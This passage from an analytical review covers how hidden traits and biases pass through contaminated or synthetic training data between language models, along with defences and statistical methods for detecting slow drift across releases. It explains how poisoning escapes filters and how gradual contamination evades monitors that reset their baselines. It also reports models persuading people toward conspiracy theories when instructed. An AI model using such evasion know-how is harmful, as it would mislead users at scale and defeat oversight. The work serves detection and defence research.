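Traits can therefore pass between models without a shared origin, but a shared origin makes the effect much stronger. Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, as in some common forms of distillation. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The ability to pass on a trait also developed separately from the ability to acquire one, so a model that learns little from a copy of itself could still influence another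 model.

These experiments used small models with harmless preferences, and some of the strongest transfer between different models came after the student had been trained long enough to damage its language ability. The number lists also came from a single teacher, while web text comes from many people and many models, so the experiments are better evidence about distillation and synthetic datasets than about ordinary crawled pages.

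### Hidden bias in ordinary-looking answers

In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues replaced the number lists with brief answers to everyday requests. They told a teacher model to favour a person, country or religion, then removed every answer that detectably referred to the favoured subject. Student models from other families still acquired the preference. For example, after training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan in 80 percent of its answers to questions about its favourites, even with a random tenth of the training examples removed. Models trained on answers from an unbiased teacher almost never named him.

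*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 11 defences that work on the data, none of which reliably stopped the transfer of hidden traits. Even a judge model that knew the method and the target flagged no more than 5.8 percent of the examples. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's rate of naming the target from an average of 60 percent to 33 percent across four targets, a larger drop than the paper's description of "marginal reductions" suggests. The rate was still far from zero, and the paper cites other work in which hidden traits survived faithful paraphrasing.

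In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher. When the team mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the share of biased examples rather than the number of examples. Including 2,000 biased examples in a set of 5,000 had as strong an effect as including 4,000 in a set of 10,000. This differs from the 250-document backdoor and fits the idea that clean text competes with contamination that has no trigger. It also suggests that a small amount of biased text would have little effect in a large mixed corpus.

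Models can pass on stereotypes as well as a preference for one name. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model with weakened safety training to transmit stereotypes about religion, race, gender and poverty through stories and computer code that did not mention the groups concerned. They tested the student models on questions where the only correct answer was that nobody could know, such as who had probably committed a crime. Bias scores rose by an average of 25.2, 19.5 and 16.4 points in three model families after training on the stories. These figures are somewhat exaggerated because they use the highest score from any stage of training. For Llama, the average rise at two fixed stages was about 22 points rather than 25.2.

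Bias increased only under specific conditions. Text from a teacher with intact safety training reduced bias, and mathematical solutions had almost no effect, perhaps because they leave little freedom in wording. When the teacher came from another model family, the average increase in bias shrank from 19.3 to 6.6 points in Mistral, and average bias decreased slightly in OLMo.

Cho and colleagues report that scores on three general benchmarks typically changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points, so routine testing would have missed the bias. However, they may have reported fractions as percentage points. One benchmark, MBPP, has fewer than 1,000 programming problems, so a single answer changes the score by more than 0.1 points, yet the reported changes on it are 0.03 to 0.05. If the figures are fractions, some scores fell by as much as 12 points, which a developer would probably notice.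 Other experiments have found that general benchmarks miss narrow changes, but it is doubtful that this one shows the same.

### Screening, training controls and several teachers

Cho and colleagues also tried to detect the bias before training. They measured whether a model assigned a dataset a higher probability when first given a statement of the suspected stereotype, and compared the result with those for 20 neutral statements of the same form. The test flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype. A developer would also have to know which bias to test for.

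Removing individual suspicious examples may not stop a trait from passing to a later model if the trait is carried by the selection of examples as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that transmits a trait solely by choosing which existing pairs of better and worse answers to train on, without anyone writing a biased answer. The effect carries over to different student models.

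Another approach limits how far the student model can move along the internal direction associated with a trait. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) used it to cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 percent with little loss on the main task. This approach also requires the developer to know the trait in advance, because they must first measure the trait's direction.

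Using several teachers avoids that requirement. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) trained a separate teacher model on each source of data and combined the teachers' predictions to write new training answers. One version of their method keeps only changes that all the teachers share. Suppose the original model gives a word a probability of 10 percent, and two teachers raise it to 40 and 25 percent. The combined score is 25 percent, the smaller of the two. If the second teacher had left it at 10 percent, the score would have stayed at 10. The system then rescales the scores to add up to 100 percent.

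In one test, two datasets both taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but number lists in the first carried hidden signals favouring pandas and those in the second favoured eagles. The final student model added the joke to 86 percent of its answers, while its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points higher than the original model's. In another test, three of four teacher models had trained on bad medical advice. Requiring all four to agree kept bad advice to at most 5 percent of the student's answers. When only three had to agree, the combined teachers gave bad advice in 36 of 80 answers.

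The defence therefore works only if the sources have different faults. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not make a claim correct, and that one person could pose as several suppliers. Shared accidental errors can also defeat the defence. If four datasets all draw on Common Crawl, they may contain the same scanning mistake or government phrase, and a rule that keeps what the teachers share would keep it.

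## How small changes in answers add up across many users

A false statement in a model's weights misleads people only if they ask about the subject, get the false answer and believe it. Most research on contamination measures only the model's output, so any estimate of the effect on people combines a few measurements with many assumptions.

### From an error rate to a number of beliefs

A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

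extra false beliefs = people who ask × rise in the false-answer rate × share who accept the answer × share not corrected later

Suppose 10 million people each ask a chatbot one question about medicines in a month, and contamination raises the rate of false answers from 2 to 3 percent. The chatbot then gives 300,000 false answers instead of 200,000, and nobody can tell the extra 100,000 from the rest. The number of false answers that lead to lasting false beliefs depends on the last two terms, for which the table uses three guesses.

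| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional false answers | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of people who accept them | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of those people whom nobody corrects | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Lasting false beliefs | 10,000 | 42,000 | 72,000 |

All these numbers are assumptions. Researchers have measured the rise in false answers only in models they contaminated themselves, not in a commercial chatbot. The rise may also differ between languages.

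The last two terms also have to describe the same people. Suppose half the users believe every answer and never come across a correction, while the other half check every answer and always find the truth. Half of all users then end up misled, but multiplying the averages across all users, 50 percent acceptance and 50 percent uncorrected, gives only a quarter.

### Who asks, and who checks

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results, give an idea of how large the first term can be. The start-up Oumi tested them on 4,326 factual questions for the New York Times. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the Overviews were right 91 percent of the time in February 2026, though Google says the study has "serious holes". Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, and Search Engine Land's *Google AI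 Overviews* concludes from this figure that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong.

That assumes every search produces a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and found that only 18 percent of searches produced one in March 2025. At that rate the figure would be about 9 million an hour, though the share may have grown since. Many searches also have no factual answer to get wrong, such as a search for a shop's website. None of these errors is known to come from contamination.

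When a search page included a summary, people in the panel clicked on a source cited in it in about 1 percent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing when there was a summary. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits, although the study could not show that the summaries caused them. Chatbot users may check sources a little more often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had the highest click rate on references, at about 12 percent. But someone who doesn't click may still doubt the answer, so these figures don't show how many people believed what they read.

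Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether people check the answers that most need it. They gave 199 participants six factual questions, a web search button and a chatbot that answered three of the questions wrongly. Eighty-two participants visited at least one non-AI website for every question, while 63 never visited one. There was no clear difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. Participants with more trust in chatbots checked less.

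Checking the chatbot's answers also had limited benefit. Visits to ordinary websites had no clear relation to accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had taken each of the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. Contamination can cause the same problem, because a false page may appear in both the training data and the search results. Participants who consulted another AI tool were more accurate overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right. The participants had installed tracking software and earned a small bonus for correct answers, so they may have been more careful than people normally are.

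Showing users a model's uncertainty does not reliably solve the problem. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical answers with different displays of uncertainty, or none. No display reliably improved accuracy, and highlighting the uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. A contaminated model may not be uncertain anyway, since models in earlier experiments switched to planted answers without becoming more uncertain.

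### Why a second model is a weak check

Asking several advisers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of m advisers makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

With five advisers and no correlation, the variance of the average is 0.20σ², a fifth of the variance of one adviser. With a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.68σ², and adding more advisers cannot bring it below 0.6σ². The formula covers only errors that average out to zero. If the same false text shifts every adviser's answer in the same direction, averaging does not reduce that shift.

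Models' errors are substantially correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they all agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

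Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and because good models will give the same correct answer where the answer key is mistaken, which counts as a shared error.

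For a user who asks one chatbot and then another, the important number is how often both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same claims. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 1 percent of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written verdicts, 3.25 percent do. The second model then accepts about a third of the false claims the first one accepted, instead of a tenth.

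Choosing a model from another developer may not do much to avoid shared errors. In tests based on verdicts read from the models' internal numbers, errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent, and it was slightly higher with another way of reading the numbers.

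Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models a mathematics test and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on just 17 problems, but it suggests that pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models are wrong together.

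None of these studies identifies the cause of the shared errors. Shared training text is a plausible cause, since many developers use Common Crawl, but hard questions and similar model designs would also produce such errors. The studies measured the correlation between models' errors, but contamination's role in it is still an assumption.

If a million people misjudge a policy for unrelated reasons, their errors largely cancel in an average or a vote. But the error caused by a slant shared by all the models they consult remains, however many people there are.

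### How much a model can change what people believe

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that false statements from a model can change beliefs. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

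| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, then, the truth had no consistent advantage unless the researchers asked the models to be truthful. GPT-5.2 was an exception. It mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among people whose model was instructed to raise it. What people said they would post online also differed from what they believed. Arguments against a theory greatly changed the posts people wrote and said they would share, while arguments for one had little effect.

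After a model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. False beliefs acquired from a model are evidently not hard to correct, at least when the correction arrives within minutes and addresses the exact claims. Users of a contaminated model would have to come across a correction by chance, and less is known about how often that happens than about any other step in the chain.

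These models were instructed to persuade, and in most of the experiments they were allowed to lie. Contamination doesn't give a model that goal. Each conversation also contained about a dozen checkable claims bearing on the participant's belief, while a contaminated model might state one false fact in an otherwise accurate answer. A single contaminated answer therefore probably has a much smaller effect on a contested belief. This reasoning doesn't extend to a wrong drug dose, because most people who ask about a dose have no prior view to defend and no reason to suspect that they are being persuaded.

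Experiments with slanted writing assistants resemble contamination more closely, because the user is trying to write something rather than debate the model. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar shift among 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which covered topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards did not reduce the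 shift.

In both studies, however, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a slant. Contamination may leave a much weaker slant, like the one that remained after instruction tuning in the experiments by Graf and colleagues. Nobody has tested whether a slant that weak affects a model's users.

The four-term chain leaves out the fact that people also pass opinions on to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a social network in which 60 percent of users let an AI alter what they write. The average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias, most strongly when the population was almost evenly divided. This result comes from a mathematical model that assumes both the 60 percent figure and the rules by which users influence each other.

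### Reasons to expect a small effect

Most people have sources of information other than chatbots. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. Nine percent had used a chatbot for political information in the previous four weeks, while 54 percent had used television. Chatbot use has probably grown since then, but few people are likely to depend on one model for all their political information.

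Chatbots can also leave people better informed. Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people to look into topics such as climate change and immigration, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by about the same amount in both groups. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, likewise found that people using ChatGPT learned more about crime rates and vaccine safety than people with no help, and about as much as people using Google. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that models could reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, though these researchers too had told the models which side to take.

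In another experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, GPT-4o changed beliefs no more when it was instructed to persuade than when it wasn't. This contrasts with the large effects that Costello and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Costello's participants discussed a single theory they were unsure about, while the British participants researched broad political issues.

These results are good evidence against the claim that chatbots generally leave people more misinformed than a web search does. They are weaker evidence about contamination. The experiment covered topics with plenty of accurate text, where planted claims should have the least effect, and a search engine may return the same false pages that a model learned from. The experiment also could not reliably detect a small change. If contamination made an additional 1 percent of answers false, and each of those moved a reader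 by a full point on the seven-point scale, the average would move by 0.01, but the estimated difference between chatbots and search had a margin of error of about 0.1.

Improvements in models may outweigh a small amount of contamination. In the Oumi test, the accuracy of AI Overviews rose from 85 to 91 percent over four months in which Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. That is six fewer errors per 100 answers, compared with the one additional error in the example above, so users would still be better off overall. But people who ask about a contaminated subject may not benefit. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked sources did not support rose from 37 to 56 percent, so answers became harder to check. The Decoder also points out that the test did not compare the summaries with what people would have found through ordinary search results, so it cannot show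 whether the summaries do net harm.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have traced the effect of contaminated training data through a model to the beliefs of a population. Zhang and colleagues warned that attackers might use poisoning to shift public opinion, but they tested only models.

The closest equivalent is an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. People judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI that had learned from slightly biased human judgements. They changed their answer in about 33 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and their own judgements became more biased. The experiment shows that bias in training data can pass through an AI to the people who use it, but it tested a simple visual task rather than questions of fact,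 and the AI was not a language model.

In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people to use a contaminated model or its matched control. Participants would ask ordinary questions, and researchers would measure their beliefs some weeks later, before telling them the truth. Suppose each person asks one question, the control answers falsely 2 percent of the time and the contaminated model 3 percent, and 60 percent of people accept what they read. The share of people misled would then differ by 0.6 percentage points, and researchers would need about 6,400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if some participants already held the false belief.

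That experiment would be large but possible. *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes research on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants. It would be harder to pretrain a contaminated model and a control that are both good enough for people to use as they would a commercial chatbot.

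## Detecting a slow change in what models say

Only a developer can build a matched control for a commercial model, so everyone else has to look for contamination by comparing the model's answers over time. A small rise in errors is hard to distinguish from chance, and even a real rise may have a cause other than training data.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a model gets 5 percent of factual questions wrong and its next version gets 5.5 percent wrong. If testers put a separate set of n questions to each version, a standard formula estimates how large n has to be:

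n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real change of this size, at 80 percent. The test needs about 31,200 questions per version, more than twice the length of the MMLU benchmark. Detecting a rise half as large would take about 122,000.

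Testers need fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that two models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unusually hard set raises both error rates and largely cancels out of the difference. The formula then becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₂ − p₁)²] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here d is the share of questions on which exactly one version is wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and offers a rule of thumb that pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed, to about 15,600 in this example. Two versions of one model should agree more often than two unrelated models, so fewer questions may be needed. If d is 2 percent, about 6,300 are enough.

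Models don't always give the same answer twice, so averaging several answers to each question removes more of the noise. Wang calculates that two models must differ by 11 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Pairing and averaging together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

These numbers hold only if the questions are independent. Ten questions about one drug provide less information than ten about unrelated drugs. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the margin of error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Making up for that would take nine times as many questions.

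Running a test twice on the same model shows how much of an apparent change is noise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) did this with questions about whether a model would take more power or resources than it needed. Two runs of an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, the smallest change Kaplan could reliably detect was between about 3 and 11 points, depending on the model and its settings.

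### A thousand topics at once

An overall error rate does not show which subjects have changed, so testers may want a separate result for each topic. If they test 1,000 topics with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each, about 50 would appear to have changed when none had, half for the worse. If 20 topics had got worse, a test with 80 percent power would correctly flag about 16 of them, but it would also wrongly flag about 25 others as worse. Published rankings have a similar problem. *evalci* (2026) re-analyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

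The strictest common correction divides the 5 percent among all 1,000 tests. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 4.06, so each topic needs about 95,000 questions per version. It takes fewer questions to run the ordinary test and repeat it with new questions on the 40 or so topics that appear worse. On average, the repeat would confirm about 13 of the 16 real changes and less than one of the false ones.

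A change in a narrow topic may take far fewer questions to detect, because contamination can change a single topic much more than it changes the average. A half-point rise in the overall error rate could mean that ten of the 1,000 topics had gone from 5 to 55 percent wrong. About 40 questions per topic would be enough to detect most of those ten, even with the strict correction. That is a total of 40,000 questions, not many more than it takes to detect the change in the average, and the results would also show which topics had changed.

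Asking the questions is cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4.1's prices as $3 per million tokens read and $12 per million written. If each question and each answer is 50 tokens long, 31,200 questions cost about $23. Writing thousands of questions about narrow subjects and checking the correct answers takes much more work, and is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of asking them.

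### Adding up small excesses

Testers who repeat a test regularly can let weak evidence build up. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from factory quality control that does this with a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of errors in test t, and k is a reference value slightly above the normal number. Results above k add to the total and results below it subtract from it, but the total never falls below zero. Testers investigate when the total passes an alarm limit, H. As Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, k is usually set halfway between the normal level and the level after the smallest shift worth detecting quickly. Testers choose H based on how often they will accept a false alarm.

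Suppose each test has 1,000 questions, 50 errors are normal, and testers want to notice a rise to 60. They set k at 55 and H at 25.

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 48 | 53 | 57 | 51 | 58 | 62 | 57 | 63 | 59 | 61 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 24 | 30 |

The cumulative sum triggers an alarm at test 10, although no single result was unusual. The standard deviation is about 7 errors, and an ordinary control chart, which judges each result separately, would usually trigger an alarm only above 71 errors. Such charts are good at catching large shifts quickly, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The cumulative sum also shows roughly when the change began, because it was last at zero in test 4.

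With these settings, a stable error rate would cause a false alarm only once in several hundred tests, while a lasting rise to 60 would take about six tests to detect. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes the method as effective for catching subtle, gradual changes in medical AI. Six tests is fairly quick for a live chatbot that is tested weekly. But contamination in training data changes a model only when the developer releases a new version, and six releases may take years. A larger test of each release is therefore better for detecting contamination than a long series of small ones. Asking each version about 8,200 questions would usually be enough to detect the same rise in a single comparison.

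### Why slow drift escapes

An attack that raises the error rate from 5 to 15 percent in one release can be detected with only about 140 questions per version. If the same rise is spread over 20 releases, at half a percentage point each, detecting the change between neighbouring versions takes more than 31,000 questions per version. Comparing the twentieth release with the original still takes only about 140.

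Testers therefore lose most of their advantage if they reset the baseline with each release. Suppose errors per 1,000 questions start at 50 and rise by 2 with each release. With the fixed values above, the cumulative sum passes its limit at the eighth release. If testers instead use the previous release as the baseline and still allow 5 errors above it, each new result is only 2 above the baseline and the cumulative sum stays at zero. The error rate could then double over 25 releases without triggering an alarm.

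Updated baselines are common in machine learning. Franck and colleagues note that software for detecting drift usually compares new results with the average of all results so far, including the latest, so part of a slow change becomes part of the baseline. A fixed baseline, however, also raises alarms about improvements and other legitimate changes. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) report simulations in which fixed baselines flagged legitimate learning and updated baselines missed attacks that were slow enough.

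A developer can compare each release with its predecessor and with a version from several years earlier. Outsiders often cannot, because companies retire old models. Outsiders can keep a retired model's answers, but they cannot ask it new questions.

### Panels of facts and decisions

The most direct method is to ask every version of a model the same factual questions. Testers can then compare the answers question by question, but the test covers only the facts that someone thought to include, and its questions may leak into training data. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of questions and a fresh one, which helps with both problems.

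Detecting a change also depends on what testers measure. *RADE* describes a simple statistic, the share of requests for which the outcome changes between consecutive versions, for example from an answer to a refusal. This statistic would miss a change from a right answer to a wrong one, since both are answers, so *RADE* recommends also checking correctness. An average over many subjects can also hide a change in a few. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, harmful training clearly shifted a model's behaviour on two of seven dimensions, but the overall score did not change.

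Recording the probability a model gives the correct answer, instead of one sampled reply, reduces noise and can reveal a decline before the answer changes. But probabilities can miss errors that appear in written answers. In three model families that Tian and Rizoiu tested, some written answers stated the planted falsehood even though the model gave the true answer a higher score. The opposite never happened. A panel should therefore also include written answers, despite the extra noise.

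Step-by-step reasoning before answering can also hide a change in what a model says. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. The model then gave harmful answers to 2 percent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 percent with it off. Running a panel only with reasoning on would have revealed almost none of this harm, yet companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. Reasoning did not reliably protect against the false facts that Slocum and colleagues planted, so the difference between the two settings probably depends on what the model learned.

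Some tests should require a decision, because a model can state a fact correctly and still act on the false version. These tests are harder to interpret than direct questions, because further training can damage a model's ability to write decisions even when the training text is true. Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama and Gemma models on true statements about capitals, and the models then answered every direct question correctly but failed most tasks that required them to write a decision. Decision scores therefore mean little without a matched control.

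### Other languages, and no search

Asking the same question in several languages, as Waight and colleagues did, can reveal contamination that affects one language more than another. *Layer of Truth* reports that planted false facts carried over only imperfectly to other languages, so a gap in error rates between languages that widens from one release to the next may point to text in one of them. Detecting such a change takes about twice as many questions per language and version, because the estimate combines four error rates instead of two. The gap could also widen because the developer improved the model's English but not its Turkmen. A false claim that spreads in every language may leave no gap.

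Many chatbots search the web, and switching search off helps to separate what the model learned in training from what it found online. If an error appears only with search on, the search results are the likely cause. If the error remains with search off, the model may have learned it in training, though it may also be guessing. An answer that is wrong without search but right with it suggests that accurate pages are hiding a fault in the model's weights.

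This test has practical limits. Some products do not let users turn search off, and the version of a model that a company sells to programmers may have different instructions from the public chatbot. For events after the training data ends, testers can infer little about contamination from the result, because the model could not have learned the facts. Testing without search also does not measure what most users see, so testers need results both with and without search.

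### Checking answers against a database

A panel tests a few thousand prepared questions, but a screen can check every answer a system gives. Alber and colleagues built a screen that compares the claims in medical answers with a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content in their test, with an F1 score of 85.7 percent. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught with precision, the share of flagged content that is harmful. The two figures imply a precision of about 80 percent, so roughly one flag in five was a mistake. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the precision as 81.3 percent.

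In ordinary use, a much larger share of the flags could be wrong, because precision depends on how common harmful answers are. Suppose 5 percent of answers are harmful and the screen wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 46 of the 50 harmful answers and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. The 10 percent is an assumption, since the published figures do not give the rate of false flags directly.

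An imperfect screen also makes a trend harder to detect. On the same assumption, a rise in harmful answers from 5 to 5.5 percent would increase the share of flagged answers from about 14.1 to 14.5 percent. Detecting that increase would take about 115,000 answers per version instead of 31,200. A popular chatbot could supply that many quickly, so the screen may still be more practical for a company than a panel, though it is less precise.

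The other limits come from the graph. The screen may flag a correct statement about a new treatment as an error until somebody adds the treatment to the graph. It can't check slanted descriptions of a government, because they contain no fixed relationship to look up. It also treats all false statements alike, so a flag doesn't show whether the model learned the falsehood or invented it.

### Searching for the source text

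If testers find that a model has started to repeat a falsehood, they may want to know which training text the falsehood came from. If the training corpus is open, they can search it for the words of the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches several trillion tokens this way, taking 4.5 seconds on average for an answer of about 450 tokens. The system looks for maximal matching spans, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as runs of text that appear word for word in the corpus and are not part of a longer match. A sorted index of the whole corpus makes the search fast.

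A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the answer, because the model could have learned the claim from other pages that worded it differently. The lack of a match proves even less. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the system became much worse at finding the source of code after the variables were renamed, because each new name broke up a match. Paraphrasing prose or changing its details, as with the arrest counts in the bushfire experiment, should have the same effect.

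### Estimating the influence of each document

Training-data attribution tries to go further, by estimating how much each training text contributed to an answer. The ideal method would remove one document, train the model again and measure the difference, but nobody can afford to do that for billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from a model that already exists:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

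Each g is a gradient, a long list of numbers that shows how small changes in the weights would affect the model's prediction of that text. If the two gradients point in a similar direction, training on the document probably made the answer more likely. H corrects for the weights' joint effect on the training error. It is far too large to compute for a language model, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

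*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these methods on small models. The team trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that supported certain facts. They compared the two models to identify facts that depended on those sentences, then checked whether the methods could find those sentences. Each fact connected two things, such as Paris and France. At best, 35 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both, or 26 percent for models trained on Wikipedia. In one analysis of the Wikipedia results, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two. Some were fragments such as a city and a date.

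These sentences may not all be mistakes, because a model can learn a fact indirectly. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts tested, and it lost only 261 of them when the team removed the supporting sentences. It may have got the rest right from related statements, by guessing well, or from supporting sentences that the filter missed. If a model can learn true facts from such scattered evidence, it can probably learn false ones the same way, and there may be no single page that caused the error.

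Larger models have given mixed results as well. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which a document supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. In other work they cite, keyword search found supporting text better than influence estimates did. Keyword search also takes much less computation. Repeating Sindlinger and colleagues' own experiments would take about 730 hours on a graphics processor, even though they used small models and scored samples of about 5 million sentences instead of the full corpora.

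Gradual contamination is a particularly hard case for these methods. If 2,000 articles repeat a false claim, removing any one of them hardly changes the model's answer. Each article therefore has almost no influence by this definition, although together they may be the whole cause. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that both this kind of redundancy and distracting documents make attribution methods perform worse. Estimating the influence of whole groups, such as all pages from one network of sites, would suit the problem better, but an investigator must first suspect the right group.

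In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) try to trace a model's answer to the training texts that influenced it. They briefly train one copy of the model to make the answer more likely and another to make it less likely, then look for training texts that the copies predict better or worse than the original did. This method outperformed earlier ones on models with known training data, but they still call attribution a fundamental open problem.

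For closed models, outsiders have only memorisation tests, which need neither the weights nor the corpus. The four kinds of evidence compare as follows.

| Method | What it requires | What a positive result shows | Can outsiders use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match search | The corpus | The same words were in the training data | No |
| Influence estimate | The weights and the corpus | Training on the text probably made the answer more likely | No |
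| Memorisation test | The model's output | The model probably trained on the passage or a copy of it | Yes |
| Retraining without the text | The corpus and a large computing budget | The text caused the change, if the difference exceeds normal variation between training runs | No |

Only retraining tests the cause directly, and a cheaper run on a small model could miss an effect that appears in a large one.

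### Other explanations for a change

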